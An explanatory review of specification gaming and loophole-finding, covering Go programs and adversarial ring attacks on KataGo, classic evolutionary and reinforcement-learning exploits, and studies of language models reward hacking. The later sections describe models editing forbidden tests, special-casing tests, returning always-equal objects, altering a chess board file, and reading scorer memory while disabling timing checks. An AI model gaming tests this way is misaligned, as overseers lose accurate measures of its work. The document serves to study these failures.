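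This success depended on how people reacted as well as on the rules. If French players learned to attack at once, the naval opening might well become a bad one. Zijlstra has adopted some of the program's ideas, but he still avoids the full opening because it commits a player so fully to one alliance. He says people stop playing this way as they gain experience, since it's safer to wait and see who is friendly. He also suspects experienced players, himself included, would do better on average if they copied the program.

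Dharna and colleagues explain this by saying that these programs maximise average reward, whereas people often give extra weight to the worst outcome. That explanation fits Diplodocus well but fits Go less well, because the early corner invasion was better than people had thought. In both games, however, the programs tested options that experts had stopped testing. The evidence for Libratus and Diplodocus comes mainly from the recollections of people close to the projects, who give no figures for how often these strategies won.

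### Human play after AlphaGo

If AlphaGo and its successors found something of value in Go, human players should have been able to learn from it. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They compared each move with the one that KataGo, a freely available program much stronger than any human, would have played. They scored the move's quality as 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the winning chances of KataGo's move and the human's.

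One study of human Go games measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game. Novelty and quality of play both rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared. Quality had changed comparatively little in the previous 66 years.

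Their regression, which accounts for differences between players and between stages of the game, connects the two trends. Before superhuman programs appeared, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to about 0.09. Professionals were now leaving known sequences sooner, with moves that were almost as good as their others.

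They might simply have memorised the machines' moves, and Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice. Among the other 60%, quality still rose.
- By move 21, 99% of openings had become unprecedented, so memorised sequences could be of little use after that. Quality nevertheless rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Players also responded better immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred sequence.
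- The researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the database, as if programs had played them before AlphaGo's victory. The rise in human novelty hardly changed.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they are less effective against a subtler objection. Professionals studied with programs like KataGo, and KataGo then rated their moves. A player who has learned what kinds of moves the program generally rates highly will score well even without choosing its highest-rated move. KataGo is strong enough that its ratings are mostly sound, but an independent evaluation would be more convincing. A new sequence can also be just a familiar idea in an unfamiliar order.

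The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to superhuman programs, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the increase in novelty and whether novelty caused the improvement. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that observing a program's reasoning seems to improve human decisions. If so, the programs' strategies contain principles that people can understand and apply in other positions, since isolated tricks would not easily explain the improvement.

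### Beating superhuman programs without playing well

Wang and colleagues trained Go programs, which they called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

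Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games by inducing it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

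When the researchers repeated the training against the protected version of KataGo, the new adversary learned to lure it into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surround the ring and capture it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary won 97% of games against it. Even with ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

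The adversary beats KataGo, which beats everybody else, but it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and used its method without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

The ring attack is one of the clearest cases in which a surprising strategy was not evidence of general ability. The attack worked, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Someone who knew only that a program had found a new way to beat the strongest Go player in the world would wrongly conclude that the program was brilliant at Go.

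KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaGo's successors, and other strong programs share the weakness that the attack exploits. KataGo's developers tried to remove it by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. That stopped the original adversary, but the attack worked again after the adversary was trained further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested stronger defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had received over twice as much of this practice as the May 2023 version, put another version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table gives the results of ring attacks by adversaries trained against each program or a closely related one.

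| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, still more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

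The defences made attacks take more computation, and some new adversaries often beat a defended program when it searched little but hardly ever when it searched more. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, but the programs did not learn to counter this kind of attack in general. When adversaries changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, in ways that people find easy to handle, the defended programs made mistakes again. One adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

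The vision transformer also failed, so the older network design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only against copies of itself may settle on a method of judging groups of stones that works in nearly all its games, and never encounter the positions where that method fails.

### What success under fixed rules supports

The results in Go refute the claim that a machine can only reproduce human play. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and professionals have adopted some of its alternatives to their own best sequences. The programs also won consistently against strong opponents, so the evidence doesn't depend on a few lucky moves.

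Winning regularly at Go also shows some ability to deal with new situations, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before. In Chollet's scheme this is local generalisation, because the board, rules and aim stay the same. The ring attacks show that even this ability can be patchy, and that playing ordinary opponents is a poor way to find the gaps.

Fixed rules also gave the programs advantages that are rare in other problems. AlphaGo could simulate the consequences of any move perfectly, play as many games as its developers had the computing power for, and learn from a final score that was never wrong. The rules allowed a fifth-line shoulder hit, so nobody had to decide whether it was an acceptable way to win. When a simulator only approximates the real world, or a score only approximates what developers want, the same kind of search can find strategies that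 succeed because of the error.

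## Case reports of loopholes in simulators, scoring rules and hardware

For a long time, researchers shared stories about loopholes mainly by word of mouth. A loophole usually meant that an experiment had gone wrong, so they fixed the bug, reran the experiment and published the later result. Three collections now preserve many of these stories.

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution. The stories they chose come from the people who did the experiments, who became co-authors. Victoria Krakovna's 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI* merged several existing lists and invited readers to submit more cases through a form. It was meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. The list had about 60 entries by April 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues discussed it in their DeepMind article. In August 2026, Dharna and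 colleagues extended Lehman and colleagues' 2018 project to all of machine learning. They advertised on social media and through their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers who had told them a suitable story before. Of their 26 cases, 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the other 10 come from published interviews, posts and papers.

The collections are not independent. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune led the 2018 project, and both co-authored the 2026 paper, as did Krakovna. The 2026 call asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Because of this selection effect, the stories can't be used to estimate how common loopholes are. They are much more useful for showing how a loophole arises.

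### Loopholes in games and simulators

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent with the game's score as its reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. According to the researchers' account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

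A little algebra shows why circling pays. Suppose that each target is worth v points, a full circle takes τ seconds and the game can last for T seconds. Circling earns about 3vT/τ, which keeps growing, whereas a boat that finishes the course collects some fixed total C. Circling is therefore better whenever

T > Cτ / (3v).

Nobody could see this from the reward alone, because it also depends on where the targets are, how quickly they reappear and how long the game lasts.

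Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps. They note that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards the agent with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. If γ is 1, the rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, so circling the lagoon earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "was given" the reward for hitting targets, while the original account attributes it to the game's own scoring. This minor discrepancy shows how easily details shift when people retell these stories.

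The hide-and-seek agents found several loopholes besides riding boxes. In an early version of the arena, which had no boundary, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for going too far outside it. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall, where the seekers could not get it. Baker and colleagues report roughly when each of the main strategies appeared:

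| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early in training |
| Building forts from boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to get into forts | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding boxes | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all boxes before building a fort | Hiders | Later still |

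Seekers can still use a locked ramp as a step, although the researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the sequence. A seeker drags a box next to the ramp, climbs the ramp onto the box, grabs the box it is standing on and pushes itself forward, taking the box along.

The sequence went further when the arena varied more. All six stages appeared when walls and rooms were placed randomly, even with one agent on each team and a fixed number of boxes. Without walls, at most four stages appeared, and most of those experiments produced only two. The box ride became worth learning in the varied conditions the designers built, although they did not plan it.

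Dharna and colleagues describe work in which Sumeet Batra and colleagues used an algorithm to find as many different gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid robot. The algorithm distinguished gaits by the proportion of time that each foot touched the ground, and Batra's team assumed that no gait could score zero for both feet. Researchers usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, since a fallen robot rarely achieves anything more, but the team removed this rule. The robot fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and barely touching the ground with either foot.

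A very similar result was already in print. Lehman and colleagues describe an algorithm called MAP-Elites that searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of foot contact times. One combination required that no foot ever touch the ground, which the team thought was impossible. The algorithm found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The hip gait therefore surprised the designers but had rather little historical novelty. It also hardly counts as a loophole, since Batra's team had lifted the restriction themselves and the algorithm was looking for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact.

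### Loopholes in laboratory equipment

Jon Bird and P. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady power supply into a regular wave. They used a board of programmable switches that accepted plug-in components such as transistors, and they deliberately left out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the rhythm. The fitness function rewarded a steady rhythm and a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second. It also gave points for any measurable output, even noise, so that the search had somewhere to start.

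One circuit scored almost perfectly, but when Bird and Layzell examined it with an oscilloscope, they saw its frequency fluctuate rapidly. The circuit was using the printed tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, rather than generating a wave itself. The fitness function sampled the output for only two milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal looked steady enough over that time. Dharna and colleagues quote Bird and Layzell's explanation that the function rewarded amplifiers "even if the output signal was noise".

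A tokamak is a fusion reactor that confines extremely hot gas, called plasma, with magnetic coils. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the coils, a job for which physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds. Martin Riedmiller, who led the work at DeepMind, said in an interview that it did so with coils intended for a different purpose. An engineer would not have used them that way because it put great mechanical strain on the machine.

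The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy, but asked the team not to use it again because they were afraid the machine would break. The team took those coils out of the network's control, retrained it and again controlled the plasma successfully. Riedmiller's recollection is the main evidence for that experiment, and it includes no measurement of the strain.

### Whether finding a loophole is creative

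Lehman and colleagues use what they call the standard definition of creativity, which requires a product to be both original and effective. Some loopholes easily meet it. A team at the University of Freiburg applied a simple version of a decades-old evolutionary method to the Atari game Q\*bert. After finishing the first level in a particular way, the agent triggered a bug that kept it on that level and gave it points more or less indefinitely. It scored nearly a million, when the previous best was about 24,000. As far as anyone can tell, no one had found the bug before, despite decades of play. Even the game's original developers, who had written a different version, did not know of it.

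Those who call such finds creative also argue that only the designer's intention separates a loophole from a solution. Krakovna and colleagues write that specification gaming is a good sign to somebody testing a learning algorithm, because the agent has found a novel way to reach the stated objective. It is a problem only for somebody who wants the intended result, such as stacked blocks. The six-legged robot is a good example, because its developers were collecting gaits so that a damaged robot could quickly switch to one that still worked. If all its feet broke, they would need a gait that let it walk on its elbows.

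This argument works for the elbow gait and the tokamak, where the system did what the objective described, but not for the radio. The circuit did not produce a 25,000-cycle wave of its own, and that is true regardless of what Bird and Layzell intended. Similarly, the CoastRunners agent earned points but never won a race. Both systems were effective only at raising a faulty measurement, so their results count as solutions only if we redefine the problem as getting a high score.

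The opposing view is that search alone explains loopholes. If random changes produce enough candidates, some will happen to exploit gaps in the evaluator, and those will survive. The system does not need to represent the rule it breaks, or even that a rule exists.

Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still rose, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs used in the test. He then varied the test inputs in the same way as those in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms now appeared that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could still replicate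 faster afterwards. Selection was enough to produce this apparent cunning, because the test kept eliminating variants that replicated quickly while being tested.

A loophole can also be easier to find than the intended solution. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many of them spun their way there in loops. Analysis showed that a very large share of the possible controllers produce spinning, while only a tiny share produce the textbook solution, which needs a delicate balance. Dharna and colleagues argue that creativity is the rule for AI agents because different algorithms keep discovering similar exploits, such as walking without feet. The spinning robots suggest a simpler explanation, that different searches may converge on the same trick because there are so many ways to produce it.

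Lehman and colleagues accept that evolution has no foresight, but they think it would be narrow-minded not to call it creative when it produces inventions that we would call creative if a human had made them. They also give evidence that search can do more than find the most immediate improvements. In one experiment, digital organisms evolved a function that checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. It appeared in about half of the populations, in a different form each time, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Some mutations along the way reduced fitness, in two cases by half, but made a later improvement possible.

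Some evidence also suggests that finding certain loopholes requires a capable search. In the dungeon game NetHack, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. They rewarded exploration using a language model's judgements of what looks like progress, and the agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier agents. It did so by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster change its appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored better.

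Judging a trick separately from the process that produced it resolves much of the disagreement. A trick can be original and effective even if blind search produced it, so it may be fair to call it creative. But to judge whether a system can solve new problems, we need to know how it found the trick and what it can do next, and the trick alone is little evidence of either.

### Tests that could separate insight from search

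One way to test whether a system understands why a trick works is to change the environment. A system that understands should be able to use the trick elsewhere, and should soon give it up where the reason no longer holds. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's agent for the video game Doom fails this test. They trained it inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game, where it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting and even extinguished fireballs as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy fails in the real game because it relies on situations that the network predicts wrongly.

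The number of trials is also informative, but only in comparison with blind search. If a share p of all possible candidates contains the trick, random sampling finds it within N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>,

and needs 1/p attempts on average. Suppose that one candidate in a million works. A system that finds it after two million attempts has done no better than chance, while one that finds it after twenty has almost certainly used some knowledge of the problem. For Watson and Ficici's robots p was large, so even a quick discovery of spinning would show very little. Researchers can estimate p by sampling candidates at random, provided that the trick isn't too rare to turn up.

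A final test is whether the system can state the rule it exploits. A person who found the lagoon in CoastRunners could say that the targets come back and that nothing forces the boat to finish, and could therefore predict that the trick will fail if the targets stop reappearing. Failing this test proves less than passing it, since people also have skills they cannot put into words. If a system has no language, researchers can test for the prediction by changing the rule and observing whether the system adjusts within a few attempts or only after long retraining. A language model that games a test may be able to describe what it is doing, but its description may not match what produced the behaviour.

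### How the hide-and-seek agents do on these tests

The five tasks that Baker and colleagues set their agents after hide-and-seek mainly test transfer. The agents had their slight advantage in locking a box and returning to where they started, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. When counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall, they did slightly worse than the agents trained to seek unfamiliar states. The fifth task was building the shelter.

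In a further experiment, the researchers copied the agents from each of the six stages and retrained every copy on the same tasks. Agents from later stages were steadily better at returning to their starting point, and those from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. The long training had evidently improved their memory for places. In the two construction tasks, however, the stage made little difference. Agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as agents that had learned to build forts, climb ramps and ride boxes.

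Hundreds of millions of games with boxes thus did almost nothing to help the agents learn other tasks with boxes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were so entangled with the original game that further training could not easily separate them. They think that where the agents did better than the others, it was because the networks reused learned perception rather than learned behavior.

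None of the five tasks requires riding a box, so they test the trick only indirectly. A direct test could require an agent to ride a box to a marked spot with no opponents. Another could remove the agents' ability to push themselves while off the ground and count how many games they play before they stop climbing onto boxes.

The 380 million games, at 240 time steps each, come to about 91 billion steps. That total somewhat overstates the difficulty, because riding boxes had little use until the hiders started to lock the ramps away. Box riding still took about 270 million more games to appear after that. It was clearly not a sudden insight, but we can't say how much better than blind search it was without knowing how often random play would produce a ride.

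The agents have no language, so they cannot state the rule, but their behaviour gives a little indirect evidence about whether they learned it. Since the rooms and the number of boxes changed from game to game, a seeker that rode boxes could not have been repeating one fixed series of movements. Trained agents also coped with slightly more boxes and ramps than in training. The hiders responded by locking every box, which targeted exactly the right weakness, but the reward would have favoured this whether or not anything in the network represented how the ride worked.

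All this makes the box ride look much more like search than insight, at least for the trained agents. The training process shows more evidence of novel problem solving. Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, then walled them in with long boxes. The same method had found another effective strategy that surprised its developers, but it had to train new agents for the different rules. If anything here can solve one new problem after another, it is the training process with its enormous supply of simulated games, and each agent it produces has learned mainly its own game.

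### What changes when the exploited system is physical

A simulator contains only what somebody programmed into it, so developers can in principle find and close every unwanted route to a high score. This is not possible with physical hardware, which has properties that nobody programmed. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, performance got worse. The circuit was apparently using subtle electromagnetic coupling that a human engineer would not have considered.

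Thompson's circuit fails the transfer test badly, since a change in the weather could have stopped it from working, but it did distinguish the signals. An exploit on real equipment can be useful because it has to use real physics, whereas an exploit of a simulator bug is worthless outside the simulator. For example, Watson and Ficici's spinning robots coped better than the textbook design with high motor speeds and with differences between robots, and they were less likely to get stuck in corners. However, using real equipment does not fix a flawed measurement, as the radio shows.

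Trials on hardware are also expensive. Nobody can run 380 million experiments on a tokamak, and a single bad one could damage it. When the boat in CoastRunners caught fire, the researchers lost nothing and could study the mistake afterwards. The physicists in Switzerland had to recognise the danger while the strategy appeared successful, using knowledge of the machine that no one had included in the objective.

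Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world too. In their view, the underlying problem is a false assumption about how the environment works, and designers make those everywhere. For example, designers of a system that manages real traffic might assume that the routing software has no security flaws because nobody thought to question it.

They add that outside a sealed simulation, the objective is physically stored in a computer or in somebody's head, and a system may be able to alter it. This has already happened on a small scale with GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution. In one experiment, GenProg compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, it and all its peers then received perfect scores.

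## Controlled tests of loophole-finding by language models

GenProg deleted the answer files without any representation of their purpose. A language model in the same position can read the script that checks its output, work out which conditions the output must meet, and write code that meets them. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often models do this.

To measure loophole-finding, researchers need a rule for deciding when a model has exploited a loophole. They can set tasks that no honest solution can pass, so that every pass is an exploit. They can also set tasks that have both an honest route and a shortcut, and record which one the model takes. Or they can read transcripts of ordinary tests and look for cheating.

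The resulting rates mix ability with willingness. Let f be the probability that a model finds a loophole, u the probability that it uses one it has found, and s the probability that its attempt works. The share of runs with a successful exploit is then

f × u × s.

Only f and s bear on problem solving. A model that found every loophole and never used one would score zero.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

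*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and alters the tests to contradict the written instructions. LiveCodeBench contains self-contained algorithm problems, and SWE-bench contains real bugs from large open-source projects. In the "one-off" version of a task, a single test expects a wrong answer, for example 3 where the correct result is 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests demand different results from the same code. The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions and leave the tests alone. They also ran the original, correct repairs against the altered SWE-bench tests and removed any task where the repair still passed.

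GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful exploits into four kinds:

- The model edits the tests, although the instructions forbid it.
- In special-casing, the code recognises the exact test and returns whatever that test expects.
- The code keeps a record, such as a count of how often the test has called it, and answers differently the second time.
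- The code returns an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods. Programmers have long known these tricks. Python's standard testing tools even include an object, ANY, that equals everything.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides a check on these results because some of its impossible tasks arose by accident. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and found that nine had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Three commercial agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hard-coded test answers in 4 of 435 attempts at the sound problems and in 9 of 27 attempts at the faulty ones. The difference is large, though only nine problems were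 faulty.

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, used nearly the same design. It told models to win against a powerful chess engine, which they had almost no chance of beating by normal play. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites the experiment as a case of specification gaming by reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Some of these models altered the file that stored the board position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lack this training, tried such methods only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The method was not new, since people have edited saved games for about as long as computer games have existed.

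### Tasks with an honest route and a shortcut

On an impossible task, a model can only cheat or give up. Thaman's benchmark instead uses tasks that an agent can complete honestly, such as searching a log or training a small model. Its loopholes exist because the set-up, like that of many public benchmarks, leaves scoring scripts and related files where the agent can read them, not because Thaman planted them.

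One task is to find all entries in a large log that meet certain conditions, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, noticed an index file that the instructions did not mention, and copied the answers from it in two steps. When Thaman removed access to such files, o3 solved the task without a shortcut, so lack of ability does not explain why it had used one.

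Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. Thaman then made the tasks harder to complete legitimately without changing the loopholes. The rate rose for all 13 models, reaching 19.6% for o3 and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Sonnet's increase on its own is too small to be reliable. The extra work probably made the models more willing to use the loopholes, since the loopholes were no easier to find.

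Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with models cheating more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. The two results are compatible because extra difficulty does not add to the incentive to cheat when honest work cannot succeed anyway. Cheating still requires understanding the code well enough to work around the test, which is easier in a simple task.

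### Reading the transcripts

METR, a non-profit organisation, measures how well AI agents carry out software and research tasks. Its tests were not designed to catch cheating, but cheating interfered with the measurements. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a very fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer had already computed the correct result to check the answer against. The program o3 wrote searched the scorer's memory for that result and returned it, after disabling the mechanism that ensured accurate timing.

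METR looked for such cases by inspecting suspiciously high scores by hand and by having another language model flag suspect transcripts for people to review. On one set of runs by an older Claude model, the first method found three exploits and the second found four. Two were found by both, so there were five in total. If the methods missed exploits independently of each other, the standard estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. That estimate is based on very few exploits, and it doesn't account for any of a kind that neither method can detect.

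METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects that this is because the model can see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also be harder and the harness is different. People who took METR's tests had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

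By 2026 the behaviour had become more elaborate. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes a later METR assessment that agents often cheated on the hardest tasks in ways "that we believe humans would not consider". This is a fairly pure case of designer surprise, because METR judged what people would think of without asking anyone to try.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action outside the scope or rules of the task. All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts, so they reflect f and u but not s. AISI treats them as lower bounds because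 its monitor misses some cases. It found no clear trend between cheating and capability.

Other studies have found conflicting evidence on that trend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that more capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, except among Claude models, but less in *SpecBench* (2026). *SpecBench* asks agents to build whole programs, up to an operating-system kernel, and compares their results on visible and hidden tests. Such conflicting results would be expected if training can make models both better at finding loopholes and less willing to use them.

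### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost useless. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. It assumes that the probability of success falls with task length t along the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where β determines how steeply the curve falls and h is the horizon, since P is one half when t = h. To estimate h well, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail on a good number of them.

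METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
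| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and o3's behaviour in Thaman's log task shows that this assumption can be wrong. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. It also removes so many failures from the long tasks that the estimate is far outside the range METR considers reliable. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

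METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The discarded runs may be the most interesting ones for studying novel problem solving. Extracting hidden source code takes skill, but METR's time horizon does not count that skill, because METR chose the tasks and timed people on them to measure something else.

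### Prompts that forbid or permit the exploit

If a change in wording alters the exploit rate, it has probably changed the models' willingness to exploit loopholes more than their ability to do so. The next table gives the largest and smallest effects that Zhong and colleagues and METR found.

| Model and task | Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | Stop and report flawed tests | 92% | 1% |
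| GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | Similar strict instructions | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, conflicting SWE-bench | Similar strict instructions | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | Option to hand the task to a person | 54% | 9% |
| o3, METR optimisation task | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% |
| o3, METR optimisation task | Use only methods the designer likely intended | 80% | 95% |

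GPT-5 could still special-case a test after the prompt changed, so its 1% rate is almost no evidence of which loopholes it can find. The option to hand over the task worked well for OpenAI's models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

METR counted plans to cheat in the model's first response and ran each prompt only 20 times, so the rise from 80% to 95% is a difference of three runs. Still, a plain request not to cheat, which most users would expect to work, had little effect on o3 in this task.

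Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested prohibitions on exploits in eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Naming the exact exploit and forbidding it brought the rate of exploitation close to zero in the sales setting but reduced it much less in the programming settings. They point out that a developer cannot forbid by name an exploit they have not anticipated.

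### Remembered or invented

A model that exploits a test may have learned the trick during training or worked it out on the spot. Only the second would be good evidence that it can solve new problems.

There is good evidence that training affects how often models exploit loopholes. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training on text, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers. In Thaman's tests, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

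Much of this training uses programming tasks with automatic tests. A model that happens to special-case a test during training is rewarded for it, and later does the same elsewhere. That would explain the much larger rise in programming and the kinds of tricks Zhong and colleagues found. But training also rewards persistence and careful study of the task, which could lead a model to new exploits as well as old ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations because they have no access to the leading models' training.

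In one of METR's cases, o3's behaviour looks very much like habit. During a task about programming contests, o3 often assumed that the contest answers were stored somewhere it could access and wrote code to read them, but no such answers existed. A model reasoning from what it saw would have checked first, and METR suspects that o3 learned the behaviour by cheating successfully in training.

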